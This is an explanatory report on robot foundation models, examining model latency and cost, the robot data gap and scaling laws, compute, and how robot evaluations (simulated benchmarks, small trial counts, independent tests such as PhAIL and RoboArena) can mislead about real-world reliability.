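| | π0 (0.57 seconds) | Astra (7 seconds) | A model reasoning at length (30 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel on a slow conveyor, 0.3 m/s | 17 cm | 2.1 m | 9 m |
| Beach ball rolling gently, 0.5 m/s | 29 cm | 3.5 m | 15 m |
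| Person walking, 1.4 m/s | 80 cm | 9.8 m | 42 m |

Astra could clear the plates from a table if nothing moved while it worked. It could not catch a rolling ball, and a person could cross a large room and reach the robot between the cameras taking their pictures and the next command arriving. In the first phase of Project Fetch, a team told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the dog in time, but a model that needed seven seconds to reply would have replied too late to stop it.

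The models in the July study are about 200 to 400 times too slow to balance a legged robot. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, and without reasoning the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

Developers don't have to wait for faster models, however. Robocurve gave Astra tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once. The task was to stand three bottles upright, and these were the results:

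| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Sending several commands at once has the same drawback as π0's action chunks, but it lasts longer. When objects are moving, it makes more sense to have the frontier model write code or call a small policy that can react by itself. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that robots would probably need a small model on board anyway, in case the internet connection fails. So Isola's idea that existing robots need no new computer may hold only for slow work among stationary objects.

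### What it costs

Even with the new controls, standing three bottles upright cost more than $4 per bottle. At that rate, the model alone would cost roughly $190 for each hour a robot worked. By comparison, ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that the Chinese company Maniformer pays people about $12 for each usable hour of housework they record with its grippers.

The cost could fall quickly. Robocurve cut it by a factor of 13 without changing the model, and another reduction of that size would bring it to about $15 an hour. But a robot would still have to work much faster than Astra does to compete with a person. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5, controlling an arm directly, took seven minutes to put a block in a bowl covered with a piece of paper, a job that a specialised model from the start-up Generalist did in seven seconds.

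A cheap, fast model would still depend on the machine it controls. A roboticist told ChinaTalk in 2025 that solving the "generalized robot brain" would get only about 20% of the way to a real impact. In Robocurve's safety test, the robot arms, which list at $2,999 each, overheated and cut short 25 of the 300 trials.

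## Whether robot skill grows with data and computing power

Ken Goldberg expects slow progress mainly because of the 100,000-year gap between robot data and language data. He told The Robot Report that he calculated the figure from how long one person would take to read all the text on the internet. He thinks robots will probably need even more data, because training them is more complex.

Reading 13 trillion words at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take about 100,000 years, or 877 million hours. A teleoperator working ordinary hours produces about 2,000 hours of data a year, so 1,000 teleoperators would need about 440 years to produce 877 million hours of it. To finish in ten years, a company would need about 44,000 teleoperators, each with a robot.

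The estimate treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of moving. A person reads about 15,000 words in an hour, while a robot running at 50 actions a second records 180,000 actions and several streams of video, most of which barely changes. Nobody knows how to convert between the two. VLAs also start from models that have learned from web images and text, so robot data mainly has to teach them movement. And robots may become useful with less data than the largest language models were trained on. GPT-3 was useful in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about a seventieth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

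The calculation for 1,000 teleoperators also assumes that all the data comes from teleoperation. Figure says its Index collection of everyday videos grows by roughly 50,000 hours a day, which would add up to 877 million hours in about 48 years. How long the gap lasts therefore depends a lot on whether videos of people can replace recordings of robots.

### What an hour of data costs and leaves out

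Teleoperation records exactly what the robot did, but *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) points out that the data tends to be repetitive because it covers few tasks and places.

People can collect training data without a robot by doing chores with a hand-held gripper like a robot's while cameras and sensors record how it moves. Xiaomi collected data this way in homes, offices, factories and outdoors. Because a human arm held the gripper, the recordings don't show whether a robot's arm could have made the same movements. Xiaomi therefore trained its model on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from robots, before testing it.

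Videos of people are easier still to collect, but Goldberg doubts that they can fill the gap, because it is hard to work out detailed 3D motion from flat pictures. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the motion matters. One model learned only to predict what happens next in 1,000 hours of first-person video. A second also learned to predict how the people's hands moved, using hand-tracking data for about half of the video. After both were fine-tuned on the same robot data, the first model succeeded 13.0% of the time on simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds, and the second succeeded 34.8% of the time.

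So Goldberg is right that pictures alone teach a robot little about movement. But about four-fifths of the 50,000 hours in the researchers' full dataset came from internet videos, for which software estimated the hand positions. Those estimates were good enough to be useful, although they can't show how hard a hand was squeezing.

| Source | Cost of an hour | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An operator's time and the use of a robot | Variety, and usually touch |
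| Hand-held grippers | About $12 in pay at Maniformer, with no robot | The robot's arms and their limits |
| Human video | The wearer's time, plus a camera rig with under $200 of parts in one open design | Forces and robot commands |
| Simulation | Computing time, once someone has built the scene | Accurate impacts, cloth and soft objects |
| Robots at work | Little extra, because a customer pays for the work | Tasks that robots can't yet do well enough to sell |

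The price of the camera rig comes from a newsletter, *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, which also describes GAUGE, a test that compared three physics simulators with measurements of real objects. None was accurate across all 14 groups of tasks, and errors were largest for sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids. These results fit Goldberg's observation that simulation works well for running and backflips but not for skilled work with the hands.

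At Maniformer's rate, 877 million hours would cost about $10.5 billion in pay, plus the cost of checking the data. The largest technology companies could afford this, so money alone need not make the gap last for centuries.

### How large the datasets are

Datasets have grown very quickly, mostly because developers have moved beyond teleoperation. *[Paper Notes] DreamDojo* (2026) puts DROID, the public dataset with the air fryer clip, at only 350 hours. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, which was trained on teleoperation data from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Its successor, introduced in *From Foundation to Application* (2026), also learned from human video. *RDT2*, like Xiaomi's model, used data collected with a hand-held device. The largest dataset here is from the American start-up Dyna Robotics (2026), which says it trained its world-action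 model, DYNA-2, on more than a million hours of first-person human video.

| Dataset or model | Hours | Kind of data | Compared with Goldberg's 877 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Robots | 1 part in 2.5 million |
| ABC-130K (open) | About 3,500 | Robots | 1 part in 250,000 |
| RDT2 | Over 10,000 | Hand-held device | 1 part in 88,000 |
| LingBot-VLA | About 20,000 | Robots | 1 part in 44,000 |
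| Open-HumanWAM-50K (open) | 50,000 | Human video | 1 part in 18,000 |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | About 60,000 | 50,000 from robots, 10,000 of human video | 1 part in 15,000 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | Hand-held grippers | 1 part in 8,800 |
| DYNA-2 | Over 1 million | Human video | 1 part in 880 |

Raw hours can overstate how much useful data a model has to learn from. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours and kept fewer than half after removing clips in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or little happened.

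### What a scaling law is

A **scaling law** is a formula that predicts how well a model will do from the amount of training data, the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. Ma and colleagues use this one:

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours of pretraining data)

Here *a* and *b* are numbers the researchers fit to their results, and *b* is the number of percentage points gained each time the data grows tenfold. In one experiment, *b* was 15.88 for tasks against unfamiliar backgrounds. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours of data should therefore add about 16 points, and so should going from 10,000 to 100,000, though the second increase takes ten times as many extra hours. Doubling the data adds about 5 points. The formula must eventually stop holding, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

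Some scaling laws predict error instead of success. Researchers show the model recordings it hasn't trained on and measure how far its predicted actions are from the real ones. This is quick and needs no robot. *EgoScale* (2026) found an almost perfectly linear relationship between this kind of error and the logarithm of the amount of data, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. *HumanScale* (2026) found a looser fit from 100 to 5,000 hours, measuring error on robot data after fine-tuning.

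A small average error doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed. A gripper that is a centimetre off while crossing empty space does no harm, but the same error at the rim of a glass can knock it over, and the average counts both errors equally. *EgoScale* reports that its robots did improve as the error fell, but a scaling law that predicts error still can't replace counting how many tasks the robots finish.

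### Testing the claims

| Model | Pretraining data | What the developers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1 million hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks after training on robot data | Rose from 20% to 53% |
| LingBot-VLA | 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation | Success on 25 tasks with real robots | Rose, with no fitted formula |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 2,500 to 20,000 hours from hand-held grippers | Success on four tasks with real robots in new places | Rose from 53% to 75% |
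| Open-HumanWAM | 100 to 50,000 hours of human video | Success on 50 simulated tasks in randomised scenes | Rose from 21.5% to 42.9% |

DYNA-2 has by far the widest range. Dyna says its scaling law is the first for transfer from human video to robots, though *EgoScale* had reported a similar law six months earlier. Dyna also says that performance improves "smoothly and predictably". According to Ma and colleagues, Dyna's law describes how well the model predicts robot actions, and task performance improves as prediction does.

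The task scores rise less smoothly. *A Million Hours of Human Video* reports an average across 14 tasks of 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% with a million. If this task is one of the 14 and all are weighted equally, it accounts for more than 6 of the 8 points gained between 100,000 and a million hours, and the other 13 tasks improved by less than 2 points on average. A steadily rising average therefore doesn't help much in predicting when a robot will learn a particular task.

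Dyna also says that it trained on video alone instead of scarce "action data", which is true only in the sense that it used no robot data in pretraining. The newsletter reports that the company labelled the video with tracked hand positions and estimates of the corresponding actions, as Ma and colleagues did.

Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests itself, and has not released the model or data. It originally announced that DYNA-2 completed tasks 1.55 times as often as its predecessor, DYNA-1. According to the corrected announcement, both models completed 99.9% of tasks, and the 1.55 refers to how often the work met customers' quality standards. The two models also have different architectures, so comparing them can't show what the extra data contributed.

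*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) is another developer's study of human video. According to the newsletter, its scores on a real robot kept rising as the amount of video increased, up to about 53,000 hours.

LingBot-VLA's developers counted the tasks that real robots finished, which is what a customer cares about. Wu and colleagues report that success was still rising at 20,000 hours of data. However, the data grew less than sevenfold, so the results don't rule out the trend flattening soon afterwards. The robots also still failed most attempts on the full set of 100 tasks. After fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations per task, the best version succeeded about 17% of the time, compared with 13% for π0.5.

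Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is known for its 100,000 hours of data, but its scaling tests used only about 20,000. Without pretraining on actions, the robots succeeded 26% of the time. Pretraining on an eighth of the 20,000 hours raised this to 53%, and the last doubling of the data raised it from 69% to 75%. By the usual statistical standard, a team would need about 875 attempts with each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that last rise. When Xiaomi tested three sizes of model on putting away shoes, the scores were 58%, 75% and 92%, which match 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12. The tests may therefore have been much too small to measure a 6-point difference.

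### What the open study found

Ma and colleagues are mostly from universities, including Peking University and MIT, though some work at NVIDIA, which sells chips for this kind of training. They tested their own model, not DYNA-2, but they released the data, code and trained models, so others can repeat the experiment.

Researchers pretrained versions of a world-action model on different amounts of human video, then fine-tuned each version on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks. Each version made 2,500 attempts in each setting. In the scenes used in the demonstrations, the success rate stayed between 87% and 89% regardless of the amount of video. Against new backgrounds, it rose from 49.1% with 100 hours of video to 73.2% with 50,000 hours. When the researchers also varied the lighting, clutter and table height, it rose from 21.5% to 42.9%.

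That last increase is about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. If the trend continued until the whole gap to Goldberg's 877 million hours was closed, success would still reach only about 77%. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but it shows how slow this kind of growth is.

Other changes can improve results much more than extra hours of video. The team's finished model was trained on the same 50,000 hours, but it also had wrist cameras, a short training stage to adapt to them, and longer fine-tuning. It scored 68.9% in randomised scenes. If the line continued, gaining that much from data alone would take about 1,900 times more video. Another of the team's models, which was also trained on robot data and received pictures of the goal, reached 84.6%.

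The variety of the data matters too. Ma and colleagues compared datasets that covered 2,288 tasks at every size with datasets that grew from 62 tasks to 2,288 as hours were added. Success rose faster when variety grew, and the researchers recommend increasing variety and hours together. But both series ended with the same 5,000-hour dataset, so the faster rise mostly reflects lower success at the start. For someone who can record only 100 hours, it therefore makes sense to cover as many different tasks as possible.

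Human video also did better than robot data in their tests once there were at least 500 hours of each. A model pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video even outperformed one pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data. The robot data came from only a few sources, and the researchers used just the head camera's images, so better robot data might have outperformed the human video. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only teleoperation can close the gap.

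The study's curve shows the combined effect of data and computing power, not data alone, because the researchers trained on 16 times as many examples per step with 50,000 hours of data as with 100. They had a good reason, since small datasets stop helping after a while. They also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the best one for each setting, which somewhat inflates the scores.

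Their tests on real robots were much smaller. On four tasks with the tablecloth or lighting changed, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, and one without that pretraining succeeded in 1 of 40. This test compares 50,000 hours of video with none, so it can't show how success changes as the amount of video grows. In another test, on 20 tasks, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the success rate without fine-tuning from 20.0% to 30.5%.

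### Whether pretraining beats learning one task

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) reports the Toyota Research Institute's comparison of a pretrained model with single-task policies. The pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks, and luck is an unlikely explanation given 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The result shows that broad pretraining rarely hurts and often helps, which is necessary for companies selling one general model, but it doesn't show how much a dataset ten times larger would add.

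Ma and colleagues' results support Skild's view that pretraining mainly lets robots learn from fewer demonstrations. Against new backgrounds, a model with 5,000 hours of pretraining and 5 demonstrations per task did better than one with 50 demonstrations per task and no pretraining on human video.

### The gap in computing power

Researchers measure the computing power used to train a model by counting calculations, because the count doesn't depend on which chips they use. Epoch AI estimated this count for 26 models that had handled objects on real robots, and fitted a trend to the largest of them. At the start of August 2025, the trend was at about 2.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly 1% of the 2.2 × 10²⁶ for frontier models.

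The 1% figure is rough, because Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the robot trend spans a factor of about 20 and the trend lies above almost every individual robot model. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, from June 2025, took about 5.8 × 10²³ calculations to train, nearly twice as many as GPT-3 but about 1/860 as many as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month later. Epoch AI's totals include the training of any language or video model that a robot model builds on. In the models it could check, the robot-specific part of the training took at most about 10²³ calculations.

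Google, NVIDIA and other companies that build large robot models have access to far more computing power than this. Epoch AI concludes that they lack a good way to use it, probably because data is scarce and perhaps because of hardware limits. If scarce data is the obstacle, robots could improve quickly once the data exists, since the computing power is already available. But Epoch AI bases its conclusion about data on experts' opinions and public comments, and low use of computing power isn't enough to establish the cause.

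Epoch AI's robot entries also end in June 2025, before anyone had announced a model trained on 100,000 hours of data or more. Computing power may already matter more than it did then. Xiaomi says it used only 20,000 of its 100,000 hours in the scaling tests because its computing budget was limited. World-action models probably need even more computing power because they also have to predict images.

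### Telling data, computing power and hardware apart

If data is the limit, a model that keeps training on the same recordings should stop improving. Xiaomi saw this when it trained on 2,500 or 5,000 hours of recordings. The error on new recordings fell at first and then rose, a sign that the model was memorising its training data. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error kept falling throughout training, so more computing power might have helped even without more data.

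Training a larger model on the same data tests more directly whether computing power is the limit. In Xiaomi's tests, model size affected prediction error less than the amount of data did, and the company concluded that data was the main bottleneck. On real robots, however, making the model four times larger raised the success rate from 61% to 79%, while eight times more data raised it from 53% to 75%. Model size and data both seem to matter, and prediction error alone would have been a misleading measure of how much.

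Karol Hausman's argument implied that if a person can do a task by teleoperating a robot, the hardware is not the limit. Operators had recorded 130 good demonstrations of each of LingBot-VLA's 100 tasks on the robots used for training, so hardware cannot explain the model's 17% success rate. But a test built from demonstrations includes only tasks that people can already do with those grippers. To find out which tasks need better hands, researchers would have to include some that operators fail at, then have the operators try again with a different hand.

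Nobody has varied data and model size independently on real robots with enough attempts to separate their effects. Testing three amounts of data with each of three model sizes, at 875 attempts per combination, would take about 7,900 attempts. That is more than four times as many as the Toyota researchers ran on real robots, but about a third of the 22,500 that Wu and colleagues ran to compare LingBot-VLA with its competitors.

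## Whether robots work reliably in places and on tasks new to them

Most scaling results come from tasks developers chose themselves, on robots they had set up. A robot in somebody's kitchen has to cope with plates, rooms and chores that were not in its training data, without constant help. Few tests measure this ability well, and the results of those that do are hard to compare.

### Four kinds of novelty

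The objects, the place, the task and the robot's body can each be new to the model controlling the robot. Many tests involve less novelty than they seem to.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of language models in ten new scenes, with only the notes and code they had kept from practice. The rooms, lighting and task details had changed, but the kinds of task were familiar.

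| Test | What was new | What was familiar |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Almost nothing | Objects, places, tasks and robot |
| LIBERO-PRO, with objects moved | Positions of the objects | Objects, tasks and robot |
| Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid | Rooms, lighting and task details | Tasks and robot, after practice |
| Helix 2.5 in 30 homes | Homes and the objects in them | Chores and robot |
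| π0.7 folding laundry on industrial arms | The pairing of robot and task | Folding laundry with other robots |
| Skild's S1 | Four tasks, each shown in one video | The robot |

Each kind of novelty also covers a wide range of conditions. Understanding Robots describes a robot from Fauna Robotics, now owned by Amazon, that could walk on almost every surface but had trouble on an "extremely high-friction, textured carpet". If one home in 50 had a carpet like that, a test in 30 randomly chosen homes would have about a 55% chance of missing the problem (0.98³⁰).

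### Where Epoch AI placed 14 tasks

In early 2026, Epoch AI sorted 14 tasks into five stages. For each task, it judged the best-performing robot, regardless of shape, on reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

| Stage | Meaning | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |
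| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
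| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items | | Working underwater |

The lowest two stages include some impressive demonstrations. One robot inserted four types of connector, including USB and HDMI, without failing. But each insertion took 27 seconds, the connectors were rigid, and nobody had tried the job inside a cramped PC case. The demonstration closest to furniture assembly was at Berkeley, where a robot positioned one type of plank while a person drove in all the screws.

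Small changes to a task can also make it much harder. Google DeepMind's robot laced shoes 70% of the time in an easy version of the task, after 2,000 demonstrations. In a messier version, it succeeded only 40% of the time, even after 3,000 demonstrations.

Folding laundry ranked higher because robots had shown they could do it reliably and could also do it in new settings. Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items like jeans, and one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

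All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with one of the other 11 tasks. Navigation tolerates larger errors, and developers can choose a body to suit the terrain, such as wheels for pavements or a submersible for pipelines, whereas a household robot needs one body for all its tasks.

Navigation's lead also comes partly from robots working in familiar places. Delivery robots served small zones in a few cities, and Epoch AI found that transfer to new buildings was largely untested because most indoor robots worked in places already mapped. Warehouse picking, the one manipulation task in production, benefits in the same way because a company can design the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, works in a zone without people. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such robots are more than 99% reliable, but that figure is weak evidence of how well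 they would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Epoch AI considers speed a smaller obstacle than transfer to new places and tasks. Robots were typically 3–10 times slower than people, but Epoch argues that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. That is only 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, so it wouldn't fully offset even a threefold slowdown. The argument is stronger in homes, where it matters little if the laundry takes all afternoon while people are out.

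### Which verdicts have changed

Cooking has the strongest case for moving up a stage. Epoch AI placed it in the lowest stage, "early research", largely because no robot had tried to learn new recipes from a few demonstrations. In August 2026, Skild tested S1 on cooking pancakes after a single video, though a person put things right after failed steps. Epoch AI had in mind a sandwich, pasta and salad rather than pancakes, but "significant limits in lab" now seems a fairer description.

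Robots are probably still at the same stage in tidying and laundry, although the evidence has improved. Epoch AI had seen no sign that Figure's robot could tidy up in a new place, but Figure has since tested its robot in 30 rented homes. The robot succeeded 56% of the time, well below the 90% reliability at laundry and cleaning that Epoch AI thought would create a large market for household robots.

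Robots have made less progress in kitchens. Epoch AI noted that they had done little with appliances other than dishwashers. π0.7 has since loaded an air fryer, but needed coaching to do it well.

DYNA-2 succeeds 90% of the time at turning a key in a lockbox, but this doesn't change the assessment of inserting small objects, because Epoch AI's version of the task requires types of keys and locks not used in training. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that uses a few hours of data to raise a robot's throughput on precise tasks. This doesn't change the assessment either, because the method improves a robot's performance at a job it can practise.

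### Nearly perfect scores in simulation

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a preprint that surveys 582 papers, found that LIBERO and two other simulations, SimplerEnv and CALVIN, account for over 70% of papers with simulated tests. The best models now average more than 98% on LIBERO and are within about two points of each other. A gap that small could come from the random seed or from which saved version of a model the researchers tested, so we can no longer use LIBERO to determine which of these models is best.

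A high score is also weak evidence of how a model will perform when the scene changes, as two models' scores of zero on LIBERO-PRO showed. Another variant, LIBERO-Plus, changes the camera angle, robot, instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and layout. ACE Robotics (2026) reports overall scores of 89.0 for its own model, Kairos, and 85.7 for π0.5.

Kairos scored at least 95.8 when the lighting, background or noise changed. If all seven types of change count equally, it averaged about 83 on the other four. That gap makes sense, because a robot can use the same movement to reach a plate under different lighting, but needs a different one if the plate has moved.

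Here is how one model, π0.5, did on four simulated tests:

| Test | π0.5's score |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% |
| LIBERO-PRO, one group of tasks | 38% |
| RoboLab-120 | 28.0% |

Different teams ran these tests and may have fine-tuned π0.5 differently, so the gaps between the scores are not exact. But the first score alone gives a very misleading idea of what the model can do.

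RoboLab-120 comes from NVIDIA, which also makes some of the models on the benchmark's leaderboard. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* explains that when a model is trained and tested in the same simulation, a high score may only mean that the model has memorised the setup. RoboLab is designed to avoid this, and it lets researchers add new tasks quickly so that models don't reach the maximum score on a fixed set.

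In simulation, GPT-6 Astra did much better than the specialised models without any fine-tuning on robot data. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), it succeeded 74.8% of the time in a continuous coding session and 66.3% when it controlled the robot more directly. The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, though in a different evaluation. This is good evidence that general knowledge helps with unfamiliar tasks. The coding session was expensive, at about $36 per successful task. More direct control cost about $2, but each reply took nearly 19 seconds.

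Simulated scores can still be useful if researchers check them against real robots. According to the survey, SimplerEnv predicted real performance well on the two robot setups it was built to copy, but not for more recent general-purpose VLAs. Researchers need to recheck a simulation for each new robot and set of tasks.

### Too few attempts

If a robot succeeds in nine out of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, a range that allows for luck in the sample, runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. NVIDIA calculates that for a 90% success rate, the interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9% with 70 attempts and narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8% with 1,030.

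Most developers run far fewer attempts. The survey found that many studies with real robots report 10–20 attempts per task, and that only 16.7% of all the papers it covered give confidence intervals or something comparable. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) looked at 13 well-known papers, including those on RT-2, π0 and GR00T N1, and found that none gave confidence intervals. The Toyota Research Institute's study was a rare exception, with 50 attempts on real robots per condition and proper statistical tests.

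Comparing two good models takes even more work than measuring one. Arkhangelskiy calculates that a team would need 600–1,500 pairs of attempts to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points.

Developers understandably don't do this, because somebody usually has to put the objects back after every attempt, and the robots break down or overheat. Understanding Robots reports that the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half, with six robots, to run 160 trials of Astra and Fable 5.1. At that pace, 600 pairs would take about 11 days of continuous work for a single task. Faster models would shorten this, but finding out whether one model is 5 points better at putting objects in a bin would still take a lot of work.

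### What counts as a success

Two success rates may measure different things, even if both are precise. Figure counted only whole tasks, Physical Intelligence gave π0.5 partial credit, and Skild counted single steps. These choices can easily affect the rates more than the difference between the robots does.

With partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, but Laurente-Ticong reports that it completed only 61 of its 100 attempts.

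A success rate also doesn't show how well the robot did the task. *How do you know if you're making progress?*, a post by the robotics company Positronic, points out that a robot that picks up five items slowly but perfectly can have the same score as one that picks up five quickly and fumbles two. A robot can also finish a task while gripping too hard or making unsafe contact, according to the survey. Yet 57.9% of the papers it covers use success rate as their only main measure.

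Sometimes the criterion for success leaves out something that people would take for granted. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in less time than the human world record. The race only measured how quickly the robots reached the finish line. Understanding Robots notes that they ran into a barrier instead of stopping as a person would, and one caught fire.

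### Independent tests on real robots

The obvious solution is for someone other than the developers to test many models on the same real robots, but few people do this regularly. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* says that robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards. In one of its examples, PolaRiS, results match real-world performance well, but its creators don't update it and chose all the entrants when they wrote their paper.

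RoboArena, which Atreya and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares models in pairs on real robots and converts the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. In the usual version of Elo, a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. This is a sensible way to rank models because comparing two models on the same task makes the result depend less on how hard the task is.

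A buyer can't tell from an Elo score how often a robot works. If one model drops the plate and the other never reaches it, the first may win the comparison even though neither cleared the table. NVIDIA says its RoboLab rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose between models using simulation, but success rates could still be quite different on a real robot. Arkhangelskiy, who runs a rival test, also criticises RoboArena for giving no confidence intervals for its rankings.

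PhAIL, a test by Arkhangelskiy at Positronic, measures how reliably and how quickly a robot works. A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The company fine-tuned four publicly available models on the same set of demonstrations, about 13 hours in total. A computer chose at random which model would run next, and the operator didn't know which it was. For comparison, the company also recorded people doing the job by teleoperation, using the same arm and gripper.

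Nothing about the objects, task or robot was new, so this should have been the easy case. The models were still much slower than the person:

| | Average seconds per item, counting a failure as 240 | Items placed within 30 seconds | Speed compared with a person, averaged over objects | Chance of beating a person on an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person teleoperating | 10.5 | | 100% | |
| π0.5 | 77.7 | 47% | **13.8%** | 10.0% |
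| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 | **51%** | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| ACT | 100.9 | 44% | 10.5% | **13.4%** |

(The fourth model, SmolVLA, was clearly the worst, and operators had to stop it for safety in 18.6% of its runs.)

A different model comes first in each of the last three columns. ACT, an older design from 2023, leads the final column because it places some items very quickly, but it does worse overall because it is slow or fails on many others. The results for π0.5 and GR00T are too close to show which is better.

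Arkhangelskiy therefore recommends comparing whole curves. For each model, let F(t) be the share of items it places within t seconds. The curve rises steeply if the model is fast and levels off below 100% if some items end in failures it can't recover from, such as scissors dropped out of reach. The difference between models A and B is the largest vertical gap between their curves:

D = max |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|

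By averaging D over the four objects, he could distinguish GR00T from ACT with 25 runs per object, and π0.5 from ACT with 30. He estimates that comparing ordinary success rates would take about 30 times as many runs. A large D only shows that two models behave differently, so someone still has to decide whether they prefer the faster model or the more reliable one.

The comparison with teleoperation also makes the models look better than they are, because controlling an arm remotely is slow. Arkhangelskiy mentions a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, presumably for someone working by hand, which would make the best model nearly 30 times slower. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation of Positronic's results from April, put the best model at 5% of human throughput and the average time between human assists at about four minutes. At about 15 assists an hour per robot, one person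 could hardly look after more than a few robots.

PhAIL also hints at what would happen in a new place. GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side or opposite sides. Moving the robot to another room, let alone another home, would change its surroundings more than that.

Positronic fine-tuned each model with its developer's standard method and didn't try to maximize its performance, so a developer could probably get better results. It also tested models that anyone can download. Understanding Robots reports that there is almost no independent evaluation of the top American models, such as Dyna's DYNA-2 and Skild's S1, so people have to rely on the companies' own videos and posts. The strongest results on new tasks therefore mostly don't come from the strongest tests.

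### How errors add up

Long tasks make all of this harder. If a robot has an independent chance *p* of completing each step, its chance of finishing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. At S1's average of 66% per step, a robot would finish five steps about 13% of the time. Even a robot that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 100-step job, such as tidying several rooms, only 37% of the time.

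This assumes that the robot never gets a second chance. In practice, if it fails to pick up a fork, it can usually try again. If it drops a glass on a stone floor, it can't. Let *r* be the share of failures that leave the robot able to retry. With unlimited retries, its chance of eventually completing a step is:

p / (1 − r(1 − p))

These are the chances of finishing all five steps when each attempt at a step succeeds 66% of the time:

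| Retries allowed per step | Every failure is recoverable | Half of failures are recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| One | 54% | 27% |
| Two | 82% | 31% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 32% |

A robot that can recover from every failure doesn't need to be very accurate if it has time to retry. But if half of its failures are permanent, such as breaking a glass, retrying soon stops helping. Its developers would do better to make it grip glasses more carefully than to let it try a third time.

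Recovery also depends on the robot detecting that it has failed. If it misses the fork but registers a successful grasp, it will carry on to the sink with an empty gripper. If it failed because it can't detect a transparent glass, it will probably fail again for the same reason, so a second attempt may help much less than the table suggests.

The steps aren't independent or equally hard either. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time on four easy steps and 10% on one hard step averages 66% per step, but without retries it would finish the whole job only about 4% of the time. Another robot might complete every step in 66% of homes and none in the rest, perhaps because of the lighting. It would also average 66% per step, but it would finish the whole job 66% of the time. If a developer publishes only the average, buyers can't tell which of these robots they are getting.

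## Whether physical AI gets less attention, and why

Roboticists sometimes complain that language models take up all the public's attention. Indirect evidence suggests that robot foundation models do get far less attention than language models. This evidence comes from searches, investment and how much space experts give to robots, because nobody appears to have published a direct comparison. Robots themselves get plenty of attention, with humanoids constantly on television and social media.

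### News, searches and surveys

Media researchers usually study AI as a single subject. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 studies, most of which found a strong increase in reporting on AI and a largely positive tone. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) also treats AI as a whole, comparing North American stories about it with those from other countries. Research like this can count stories about both humanoid robots and chatbots as AI news, so a rising total doesn't show how much coverage each received.

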